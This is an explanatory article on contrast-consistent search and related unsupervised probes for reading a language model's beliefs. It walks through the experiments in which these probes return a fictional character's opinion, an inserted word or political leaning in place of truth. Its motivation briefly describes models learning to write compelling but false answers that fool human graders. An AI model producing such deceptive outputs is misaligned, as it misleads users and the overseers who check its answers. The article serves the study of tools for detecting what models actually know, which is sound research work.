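# When unsupervised probes read a character's opinion instead of the language model's own

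## How a consistency probe looks for a model's beliefs

A consistency probe is a tool for finding out what a language model believes without relying on the model's answers or a list of correct ones. It searches for a feature in the numbers the model computes as it processes a statement and its opposite, looking for one that takes opposite values for the two. Truth is one such feature, but there are others, and in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found that these probes could return the opinion of a fictional person mentioned in the prompt.

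A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word read so far. The next layer computes new numbers from those, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next word. The numbers at an intermediate layer are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations, such as what language it is in or whether a review is favourable. Training a probe does not change the language model.

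In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave several reasons to distrust a model's answer when asked whether something is true. A model that imitates human writing will reproduce common human mistakes. A chatbot trained to keep people engaged may learn to write compelling but false text. If people grade the answers, training favours answers that look right to the graders, and these can be wrong when the questions are too hard for the graders. They argued that bigger models probably won't fix this, because the fault lies in the training objective rather than the model's abilities. But knowing whether a text is true helps to predict what comes next, so the activations may carry that information even when the output is false.

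Researchers disagree about how much probing a model's internals gains over reading its outputs. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of scoring candidate answers to factual questions in three models. Scoring from the internals revealed more knowledge than any output-based method, with an average relative gap of 40%. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) supports a more modest view of the advantage. It traced the model's verdict from the activations to the printed answer and found that the verdict is lost at the last step, so the knowledge is misread more than hidden.

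Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. That works only where people know the answers. It also teaches the probe what people think, and nobody has labels for what the model thinks. Burns and colleagues therefore designed a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), to work without labels.

### A film review, twice

CCS starts from contrast pairs. For example, a researcher writes a prompt that quotes the film review "I loved this movie" and asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The researcher then makes two copies of the prompt, adding the answer "positive" to one and "negative" to the other, runs both through the language model, and saves the activations at the final word of each. One copy ends in the right answer and the other in the wrong one, but the probe is trained without labels showing which is right.

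The two halves differ in two ways that matter here: they end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. The difference in words is obvious and useless. To get rid of it, CCS normalises the activations. Write $\phi(x_i^+)$ for the activations of the positive half of pair $i$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ for those of the negative half. Then

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-,$$

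where $\mu^+$ is the average over all positive halves in the dataset and $\mu^-$ the average over all negative halves. A rescaling follows, which Burns and colleagues considered inessential.

A toy case shows what the subtraction does. Suppose a single activation equals 5 when the last word is "positive" and −5 when it is "negative", plus 1 if the answer is right and minus 1 if it is wrong. The two halves are then 6 and −6 for a favourable review, and 4 and −4 for a hostile one. If half the reviews are favourable, the "positive" halves average 5 and the "negative" halves average −5. Subtracting these averages leaves +1 and −1 for the favourable review and −1 and +1 for the hostile one, so the remaining values depend only on whether the answer is right.

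The toy case also shows two things the step depends on. If every review in the dataset were favourable, the averages would be 6 and −6, and the subtraction would wipe out the truth along with the word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but someone with unlabelled data cannot check the balance. The other dependence is on what comes next in line. As Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, put it, CCS removes the most salient difference between the halves and implicitly assumes that the second most salient is the knowledge one wants. (The salience of a feature is how much of the variation in a set of activations it accounts for.)

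### The loss

The probe itself is about as simple as a classifier can be:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b).$$

The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function $\sigma$. The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of activations. The output is supposed to be the probability that the text $x$ is true.

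With labels, one would adjust $\theta$ and $b$ until the outputs matched them. CCS adjusts them to make a different quantity small, the sum of two terms averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless one of the two outputs is close to zero. The confidence term isn't enough on its own either, because a probe could satisfy it by outputting 0 for everything.

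Suppose that for "I loved this movie" a partly trained probe outputs 0.9 for the positive half and 0.2 for the negative half. The outputs sum to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the pair's total loss is 0.05. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce the total to 0.0025.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) makes one repair to this loss. The original confidence term counts an output near 0 as confident but not an output near 1, which biases the probe towards low outputs for no good reason. A probe forced to give the same number to every text would have the lowest loss at 0.4. The symmetric version squares the smallest of four numbers, $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. In the worked pair, the smallest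 is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the confidence loss drops from 0.04 to 0.01.

After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "positive": 0.9 from the positive half, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the negative half. CCS averages them to 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the predicted answer is "positive". This rule is called the induced classifier, and reported accuracies refer to it.

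The loss can sort questions into two groups but does not determine which group is true. If the two outputs were swapped, so that the positive half got 0.2 and the negative half 0.9, both loss terms would stay the same, but the average would become 0.15 and the answer would flip to "negative". Burns and colleagues settled this by trying both assignments on the test set and keeping the more accurate one, a step that Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. This uses labels, but only to make one binary choice. Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to avoid labels entirely, though they did not use it in their evaluations. If statements A and B land in different groups, one of them must be false, so "A and B" must be false too, and whichever group the combined statement lands in is the false one.

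Because the labels "true" and "false" are assigned whichever way scores better, no probe can score below 50%. A probe that tracked the opinions of someone who was reliably wrong would look like an excellent detector of truth once its labels were flipped.

### Two probes without the loss

The idea that truth can be recognised by its logical behaviour makes CCS attractive, but it may contribute little to the method's accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that subtracts the normalised activations of each negative half from those of its positive half, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The probe projects each difference onto that direction and answers according to whether the result is above or below zero. Averaged over their models and datasets, it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

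Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, concluded from the closeness of the two scores that the contrast pairs do the heavy lifting. There is also a mathematical reason for the closeness, for which Emmons credits Nora Belrose. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the positive and negative halves along some direction. Normalisation makes both average to zero, so the spread of their difference is

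$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms grow when the halves lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term grows when the halves fall on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Searching for the largest spread in pair differences is therefore similar to searching with CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues added k-means, an even cruder method that divides the pair differences into two clusters. It assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The same comparison with the labels determines which cluster counts as "true". Neither k-means nor principal component analysis includes any condition about negation or probability, so if all three methods go wrong in the same way, the CCS loss is unlikely to be the cause.

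### Three things a probe might return

Burns and colleagues justified calling the result a belief by assuming that truth is consistent under negation and that few other features inside a language model are likely to be. If that holds, a probe that finds a consistent feature has probably found truth.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, even after a correction for the models' tendency to favour one answer word. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put a string of absurd answers before the question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to represent correct answers internally even when it wrote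 wrong ones. But the researchers noted that putting correct answers before the question had much the same effect, so the added text may have confused the model simply because it was strange.

The assumption is less secure than these numbers suggest. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) reformulated CCS to return a ranking of candidate directions and applied it to COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. The top direction appeared to track whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, because the two options often differed in that respect as well as in correctness. It did not track which answer was right, but the second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

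A feature that tracks whether something is pleasant or unpleasant is clearly not a belief, but truth-like features are harder cases. These features treat a statement and its negation as opposites, regardless of whose belief they reflect. A person who thinks a review is positive also thinks that it isn't negative, so a representation of that person's opinion is just as consistent as a representation of the truth. Burns expected a model to have only a few such features and hoped to pick out the right one afterwards.

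A probe that gives sensible, consistent answers about film reviews might be returning any of three things: the correct answer, defined as the dataset's label; the opinion of a character, meaning any person described or voiced in the prompt; or the model's own view, which is what the network itself takes to be true, if there is such a thing. These are easy to confuse. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) introduces the output of a CCS probe as something that can be read as the model's "internal estimate of the truth", which assumes that the probe has found the model's own view.

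Test accuracy can't show what a probe has found, because it measures only how often the induced classifier matches the labels. Suppose there are 400 reviews as easy as "I loved this movie", a character called Alice judges each one correctly in the prompt, and the network has its own view, which is also correct every time. A probe would score 400 out of 400 whether it returned the correct answer, Alice's opinion or the network's view.

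Imperfect scores are just as hard to interpret. Schouten and Bloem measured an accuracy of about 87% for CCS on Llama-2-7b, using IMDb, a standard collection of film reviews. The probe could be accurately reading a model that misjudges 13% of the reviews, or it could equally be misreading a model that misjudges none.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets often contain no feature more salient than truth, so evaluations on them may be too optimistic. Finding out what a probe is tracking requires prompts on which the candidate features differ. This is easy to arrange for a character's opinion, since an experimenter can write any opinion into the prompt, but much harder for the network's own view, because nobody has an independent record of it.

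## The experiment with Alice's stated opinion

To separate a character's opinion from the truth, Farquhar and colleagues chose the opinion at random and wrote it into the prompt. Their main test used IMDb film reviews. The prompt introduces Alice, a fictional expert at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The review follows, then Alice's verdict ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the question "What do you think?" and the start of a reply, "I think it is". Two copies of this text, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative", form the contrast pair.

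This prompt involves Alice, who is only mentioned, and the speaker, who is the "I" of the last line and the character whose words the model is continuing. Alice's verdict is the same in both halves of a pair, and only the speaker's answer changes. The remark about copying gives the speaker a reason to agree with Alice, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Scoring each probe twice

Random verdicts keep Alice's opinion from coinciding with the right answer. Take 400 reviews, half of them favourable, and let a coin decide what Alice thinks of each. She will be right about roughly 200 of them. The researchers can then score a probe's predictions against the reviews' labels and again against Alice's verdicts:

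| What the probe tracks | Accuracy on the review | Accuracy on Alice |
|---|---|---|
| The review's sentiment | 100% | 50% |
| Alice's opinion | 50% | 100% |
| Something unrelated, such as the review's length | 50% | 50% |

A real probe may track a mixture, but the two scores constrain each other. Call the accuracy on the review $r$ and the accuracy on Alice $a$. Where Alice is right, a prediction that matches the label also matches her verdict. Where she is wrong, every prediction matches exactly one of the two. If $g$ is the probe's accuracy on the reviews that Alice gets right, and she is right exactly half the time, then

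$$r + a = g + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Since $g$ can't exceed 1, the two accuracies can't add up to more than 150%. A probe that scores 95% on Alice's opinion can therefore score at most 55% on the review. But a probe can also score 50% on the review without having picked up Alice's opinion at all, so a drop in accuracy on the review alone doesn't show that the probe is reading a character's opinion instead.

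### Models, datasets and probes

The experiment used three language models. Chinchilla-70B is a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. T5-11B is a Google model with 11 billion parameters that was also used in the original CCS work. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B that Google trained further to follow instructions. All three date from 2019 to 2022 and are weak by the standards of 2026.

For Chinchilla, the researchers took activations from layer 30 of 80. The T5 models have an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which generates new text, and the researchers used the encoder's output. For every model, they used the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

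Besides IMDb, the experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and DBpedia, where the task is to identify the topic of a short text. Each DBpedia prompt lists the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one as choice 1 and choice 2, and Alice favours one of them. The right answers were balanced in all three datasets.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the three unsupervised probes (CCS with the symmetric loss, the principal-component method and k-means) on each set of activations. They used an untrained probe with random weights as a floor and logistic regression, a standard classifier trained here on the correct labels, as a ceiling. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different sets of starting weights. The original CCS work had reported only the run with the lowest loss, but they reported all 50 to see how robust the methods were.

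They trained separate probes for the prompts with Alice and for a plain prompt that mentions nobody. The experiment therefore tests what a probe learns when its training data contain someone's opinions, not whether an opinion added later would mislead a probe trained on plain reviews.

### Alice's opinion wins

With the plain prompt, all three unsupervised methods accurately predicted the sentiment of IMDb reviews from Chinchilla's activations. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, all three accurately predicted her opinion but not the review's sentiment. The 50 CCS runs didn't split into two groups, so unlucky starting weights don't explain the failure. The CCS loss probably isn't the cause either, because principal components and k-means failed in the same way.

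The sentiment was still present in the activations when the text mentioned Alice's opinion, though it was less prominent. If it had been missing, no probe could have found it, and the failure would have been little evidence about the methods. When the researchers plotted the activations along the three directions of greatest variation, the points fell into two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group had subgroups according to the review. Logistic regression also worked well in this experiment, as it did in all the others.

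The second observation is weaker than it looks, because Farquhar and colleagues report the labelled probe's accuracy on its training examples, and a classifier with thousands of weights can do well on those partly by memorising them. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the test on another model, Mistral-7B, training on 70% of the data and testing on the other 30%, and its labelled probe reached 85% accuracy. This result and the plot make it fairly safe to say that the unsupervised probes missed a sentiment that was detectable.

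The results were similar for BoolQ, DBpedia and the T5 models, with the unsupervised methods most often finding Alice's opinion. But some of these combinations are poor tests of whether her opinion displaced the truth. Chinchilla's accuracy on BoolQ wasn't high even with the plain prompt. On DBpedia, the unsupervised probes of T5-11B were around chance even when the prompt didn't mention Alice, although the labelled probe could solve the task. In such cases, low accuracy on the question can't be attributed to Alice, so only the accuracy on her opinion is informative.

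### Saying it again, and looking in other layers

Emphasis mattered for one of the models. The researchers varied how many times the prompt states Alice's opinion, from zero to seven, always with the same verdict. The first statement is "Alice thinks it is positive", and later ones add that she says it's clearly positive, or definitely positive. With zero statements, the prompt still introduces Alice as an expert but gives no hint of her opinion, so a probe can only guess it.

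One statement from Alice was enough for the probes of Chinchilla and T5-11B to track her opinion. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more statements to show the same pattern, so the researchers gave it five in the main comparison. Even then, its CCS runs tended to split into two groups. The researchers suspect that instruction training made the model more robust. This is plausible because T5-FLAN-XXL started out as T5-11B, but the comparison covers only two models.

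The review and its correct label stay the same as more statements are added, so the repetition shouldn't affect a probe that tracks the truth. However, the test varies more than emphasis, because the added sentences also introduce some new content. The third one says that Alice "is sure you also think it is positive", which is a claim about the speaker as well as the film.

The choice of layer mattered much less. Probes at every layer tested in Chinchilla had the same problem after a single statement of Alice's view. Other layers were worth testing because a model might register her remark in its early layers and form its own assessment of the review later, which would have made layer 30 the wrong place to look. With the plain prompt, k-means and principal components generally matched or beat CCS across the layers.

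### Banana and Shed

Before the experiment with Alice, Farquhar and colleagues ran a cruder version. They added a meaningless word after the answer in the plain prompt, "Banana" for a random half of the questions and "Shed" for the rest. Both members of a contrast pair got the same word.

With Chinchilla on IMDb reviews, all the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy. Principal components and k-means sorted the questions by the added word instead. A substantial number of the 50 CCS runs identified the word with 100% accuracy, while others didn't. CCS can be very stable on reviews without the added word. When Schouten and Bloem trained it on Llama-2-7b from 30 different starting points and read the activations at the answer word, its accuracy hardly varied. The added word seems to have given CCS another solution to reach in training.

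In this control, the same procedure that returned Alice's opinion also returned "Banana", an arbitrary word that nobody in the prompt believes. Its success with Alice therefore doesn't show that it had found anything like a belief, which makes it harder to conclude that consistency probes are especially likely to find beliefs.

In another respect, the experiment with Alice's opinion is the more demanding test. "Banana" and "Shed" come at the end of the prompt, where the researchers took the activations. Alice's opinion comes earlier, and the last word is the speaker's answer, so a probe can recover her opinion there only if the network has carried information about it forward. An opinion in the middle of a text might also appear in real data, unlike a stray "Banana".

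The probes didn't always find the inserted feature. On DBpedia, the most prominent direction in Chinchilla's activations separated the questions by the correct choice, and the second most prominent separated them by the added word. There, principal components and k-means did well on the actual task, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word. The added words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL than on the other two models. The probes seem to have followed whichever feature was most prominent, which could be the truth for some combinations of dataset and model.

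### Repetitions on newer models

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated both experiments with nearly the same prompts on six models with fewer than 10 billion parameters each, among them Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The original normalisation gave these average accuracies on the review's sentiment for Mistral-7B:

| Probe | With a random word | With Alice's opinion |
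|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 94% | 85% |
| Principal component | 51% | 68% |
| CCS | 53% | 56% |

The random-word result held up well. Both unsupervised methods were close to chance on the sentiment, and the CCS probes identified the added word with high accuracy. The result for Alice was more mixed. CCS reached only 56% accuracy on the reviews, but only a few of the 50 probes had picked up her opinion, and most tracked neither her opinion nor the sentiment. On the other models, her opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than in the 2023 experiment.

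It is unclear why the effect was weaker. The prompts in the repetition stated Alice's opinion only once, which may simply have been too little for some of these models, as it was for T5-FLAN-XXL. Model size might also matter, since Mistral-7B has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and small models may represent other people's opinions less distinctly. But a single statement was enough for T5-11B, which isn't much bigger than Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B probes also read activations three quarters of the way through the network, against less than half for Chinchilla, but the repetition got comparable results at other depths.

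The same study also measured how often the models were right when they completed the prompt themselves. A model that always copied Alice would be right half the time. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was right 93% of the time without her opinion and 92% with it, so her opinion hardly affected its answers. Mistral-7B dropped from 68% to 59%. Phi-2, the predecessor of Phi-3, improved from 54% to 68%, and the other three models barely changed. A stated opinion evidently affects different models' answers differently, even when the prompt says that everybody copies it.

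The most recent test replaced Alice with a professor and film reviews with school mathematics. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a problem with two proposed solutions, one right and one wrong, and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. A sentence of the form "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 42" came before the solutions. The professor's number matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

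For most of the methods compared, including CCS and principal components, accuracy dropped by over 10 percentage points when the professor appeared. The comparison also covered methods that read off the model's answer and a probe trained with labels on an easier task, so the problem isn't limited to unsupervised probes. The drop by itself shows interference, but it doesn't show that the probes had switched to reporting the professor's view, for the same reason that 56% on Mistral-7B doesn't show that CCS was reporting Alice's.

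The same researchers tried two other distractions, again unrelated to which solution was right. Adding extra punctuation to one solution left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing its grammatical tense left most within 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That would fit the earlier results, but it remains a hypothesis, because the evidence that salience differs is the same difference in accuracy it is meant to explain.

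CCS is still used on models of this generation. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applied it to 16 of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using pairs of harmful and harmless statements on which no character gave an opinion. For a model as large as Chinchilla, the stated-opinion result still comes from the 2023 experiment.

All these distractions are artificial, because a researcher added them. Canavan and colleagues partly address this limitation by using political leaning as a distraction that was already present in a collection of claims checked by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each claim has a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Even when the model was asked whether a claim was factually correct, the predictions of nearly every method agreed better with the claim's political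 leaning than with its correctness. The only exceptions were probes that combined many principal components.

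## How an opinion gets through normalisation and the loss

CCS looks for a feature that changes between the two halves of a contrast pair, but Alice's verdict is the same in both. On the face of it, the method should have ignored her. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, describes how this puzzle came up in an online discussion of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues and led to new experiments. (LLMs are large language models. An XOR, or exclusive-or, is true when exactly one of two things is true.)

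Suppose a probe reads Alice's verdict directly and outputs 1 when she thinks the review is positive and 0 when she thinks it is negative. Both halves get the same output, so the consistency loss is (1 + 1 − 1)² = 1 if she thinks the review is positive and (0 + 0 − 1)² = 1 if she thinks it is negative. That is the highest value the consistency term can reach. A probe that output 0.5 for every text would do better, with a total loss of 0.25.

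The direct reading would also be useless as a classifier, because when both halves get the same output, the induced classifier's average is 0.5 whatever Alice thinks. So the probes must have learned something else. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied in the discussion that it was a combination of Alice's verdict and the appended answer.

### The agreement feature

The combination is the agreement feature, which is on when the appended answer matches the opinion stated earlier in the prompt. There are four cases:

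| Alice's verdict | Appended answer | Direct reading of her verdict | Agreement feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | "positive" | 1 | 1 |
| positive | "negative" | 1 | 0 |
| negative | "positive" | 0 | 0 |
| negative | "negative" | 0 | 1 |

Her verdict is the same throughout a pair, but only one of the two answers agrees with it. A probe that reads the agreement feature therefore outputs 1 for one answer and 0 for the other in every pair. These sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. The confidence loss is also zero because one of the outputs is 0.

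The induced classifier then outputs Alice's opinion of the review. When she thinks the review is positive, the average is (1 + (1 − 0))/2 = 1, and the answer is "positive". When she thinks it is negative, the average is (0 + (1 − 1))/2 = 0, and the answer is "negative".

Likewise, a probe for the review's real sentiment has to be on when the appended answer matches the review and off when it doesn't. The loss has no term that favours a match with the review over a match with Alice's opinion.

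To use the term in Marks's title, disagreement is the exclusive-or of "Alice thinks it is positive" and "the answer is 'positive'". Agreement is its opposite, so reversing the signs of the weights turns a probe for one into a probe for the other.

### Any grouping of the questions will do

The same trick works for much more than opinions. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$, and take the probe with outputs $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues is that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its induced classifier is $h$. The proof consists of putting the outputs into the definitions:

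$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = 0,$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0,$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right] = h(q).$$

The second line is zero because $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. A real probe's outputs never reach 0 or 1, so it can only approach this loss.

The rule could label each review by its sentiment, by Alice's verdict, or by whether it has an even number of letters. For 400 reviews there are $2^{400}$ such rules, and the loss ranks them all equally.

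A second theorem uses the symmetric loss to extend the result to imperfect probes. Replacing each output in the earlier pair, 0.9 and 0.2, with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8. The sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, and the smallest number in the confidence term is still 0.1, so the loss is unchanged, but the answer flips to "negative". Doing this for any subset of questions also leaves the loss unchanged, so for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that gives those answers. The comparison with labels after training doesn't help, because it can only flip all the answers at once.

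These theorems refute the argument that the form of the loss singles out truth, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't predict what CCS will find. The theorems show that a probe with the right outputs exists, but a weighted sum of activations may not be able to produce those outputs. If nothing in the activations tracks the number of letters in a review, a linear probe can't learn it. (With fewer texts than activations, the probe could fit almost any grouping of the training texts, but the fit wouldn't carry over to new ones.) The theorems also don't establish which feature a probe will learn when several are available.

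### A network with five activations

A toy example shows how normalisation lets Alice's opinion through, and why the opinion can beat the review. Let $a$ be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let $b$ be Alice's verdict and $t$ the review's sentiment, coded in the same way. Multiplying two of these shows whether they match: $ab$ is +1 when the answer agrees with Alice and −1 when it doesn't, and $at$ is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. Suppose the activations for each text are

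$$(a,\; b,\; t,\; 3ab,\; at).$$

The factor of 3 is an arbitrary choice that makes agreement with Alice more salient than agreement with the review.

Alice's verdicts are random, as in the experiment, and both verdicts and sentiments are balanced. The positive halves have $a = 1$, so they are $(1, b, t, 3b, t)$, and their average is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The negative halves are $(-1, b, t, -3b, -t)$, with an average of $(-1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Subtracting the averages sets the first number to zero in every text, which removes the appended answer as intended. It leaves the other four as they were:

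| Alice's verdict | Sentiment | Positive half | Negative half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (0, 1, 1, 3, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −3, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 6, 2) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 1, −1, 3, −1) | (0, 1, −1, −3, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 6, −2) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, −1, 1, −3, 1) | (0, −1, 1, 3, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −6, 2) |
| −1 | −1 | (0, −1, −1, −3, −1) | (0, −1, −1, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −6, −2) |

Subtracting one half from the other cancels the plain verdict and the plain sentiment, leaving only the products, which become $6b$ and $2t$. Their variances are 36 and 4, so Alice accounts for 90% of the variation in the differences. The top principal component is the fourth number, and its sign is her verdict. K-means should also separate the four points by her verdict, because the tightest two clusters are the two 6s and the two −6s.

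Alice's opinion gets through normalisation because it varies from one review to the next. If she thought every review was positive, $3ab$ would equal $3a$, and normalisation would remove that term along with the answer.

A stronger normalisation that removed all products would leave the probe with nothing to find, because the sentiment also survives only as a product, $at$. A repair has to remove $ab$ and keep $at$, which the later method of cluster normalisation attempts to do.

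The toy activations are made up, but the product $ab$ has to be there in the real ones. Take the average of any single activation over all texts with a given answer and a given verdict. Whatever the network does, one can write the four averages exactly as

$$m + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab$$

for some constants $m$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Normalisation removes $m$ and $\alpha a$. Subtracting one half from the other cancels $\beta b$ and leaves $2\gamma b$. The principal-component and k-means probes see nothing but these differences. They recovered Alice's verdict from Chinchilla, so $\gamma$ must have been large for at least some of its activations. The same reasoning applies to "Banana" and "Shed", which those two probes also recovered.

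### Rescaling neurons doesn't equalise features

The toy example left out the second step of normalisation, in which Farquhar and colleagues divided each neuron's activation (each number in the list) by its standard deviation. In the toy network, the fourth number has a standard deviation of 3 and the fifth of 1, so this division would have made both products the same size and removed Alice's advantage.

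That works only because each product has a neuron to itself, and networks usually spread a feature over many neurons. Suppose instead that two neurons carry the products as

$$n_1 = 3ab + at, \qquad n_2 = 3ab - at.$$

Each neuron has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so rescaling divides both by $\sqrt{10}$. The sum of the two neurons still depends only on Alice and their difference only on the review, and the variance of the sum is still nine times that of the difference.

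Rescaling every direction, rather than every neuron, would remove Alice's advantage. But the differences would then vary equally in all directions, so principal component analysis could not single one out.

### Why the loss follows salience

CCS doesn't look for the direction of greatest variance, at least not explicitly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains why it tends to end up there anyway, using the identity for $\text{Var}(X - Y)$ given earlier, with $E[X^2] + E[Y^2]$ as the confidence part and $-2E[XY]$ as the consistency part. For the toy network, these are:

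| Feature | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's verdict, $b$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sentiment, $t$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Agreement with Alice, $3ab$ | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Agreement with the review, $at$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The consistency part of the loss rules out the plain verdict, which is Marks's objection in another form, but it allows both products. The larger product has the lower loss on both parts.

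A CCS probe that puts a weight of 1 on the fourth number outputs about 0.95 for one half and 0.05 for the other. The same weight on the fifth number gives 0.73 and 0.27. Both pairs of outputs sum to 1, but the confidence loss is about 0.002 for the first and 0.072 for the second. A weight of 3 on the fifth number would make the losses equal, so a perfect optimiser with unlimited weights could get the loss equally low with either number, as Theorem 1 implies. But training starts with small weights and runs for a limited number of steps, and a larger feature produces a lower loss sooner.

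Schouten and Bloem tested each term of the CCS loss by training probes on Llama-2-7b without it. On IMDb reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% without the consistency term and to 60% without the confidence term. The confidence term is meant only to prevent a probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, so they also tried preventing that in other ways, but accuracy didn't recover. When they compared the learned weights with the directions of greatest variance in the activations, they found that the confidence term pulls CCS towards those directions. Probes trained on the consistency term alone had almost no component along them.

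Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be relative, meaning that the sum of the two halves should be small compared with the difference between them. This fixes a real fault, since outputs along a direction with hardly any variation are close to 0.5 and so trivially consistent. But it wouldn't stop a probe from picking Alice's opinion in the toy network. Both products cancel perfectly when the halves are added, so a version based on the ratio of variances scores them equally, and a version based on the difference between the variances picks the larger product, which is Alice's.

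*Cluster-norm* also derives another feature that would satisfy the loss, a mixture of the inserted opinion and the truth, written $abt$ in the toy notation. A probe that followed it would answer "positive" whenever Alice was right. With random verdicts, its answers would match the review's sentiment half the time and Alice's opinion half the time, so it would look like a probe that had learned nothing. Some of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B that tracked neither Alice nor the sentiment could have followed this feature, but we can't tell from those two accuracies.

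### Marks's test of arbitrary combinations

The agreement feature could be useful to a network, because what a speaker writes next may depend on whether the speaker has just agreed with an expert. It is much harder to see why a network would represent a match between "positive" and "Banana".

Shah suggested that such combinations might be common. If a network has separate directions for two features and for their exclusive-or, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum. Shah expected this to be especially useful when a "yes" or "no" follows a statement, but explicitly did not claim that networks would have an exclusive-or direction for every pair of features.

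Marks thought even the weaker claim was very unlikely. If a network has directions for only two features, the four combinations of on and off form the corners of a square. A straight line can cut off one corner, which is enough for "both" or "either". Exclusive-or groups opposite corners together, and no straight line can separate one pair from the other. The network would need an extra direction for exclusive-or, and roughly $2^N$ extra directions to do this for all combinations of $N$ features.

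Another argument came from how well probes transfer. Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on statements that begin with "Alice:" and tests it on statements that begin with "Bob:". In the training data, "this is true" always has the same value as the exclusive-or of "this is true" and "this begins with Bob". If the two were equally salient, the probe would rely on both equally. They have opposite values on the Bob statements, so the probe's accuracy there would be 50%. Labelled probes often do better than that when the setting changes.

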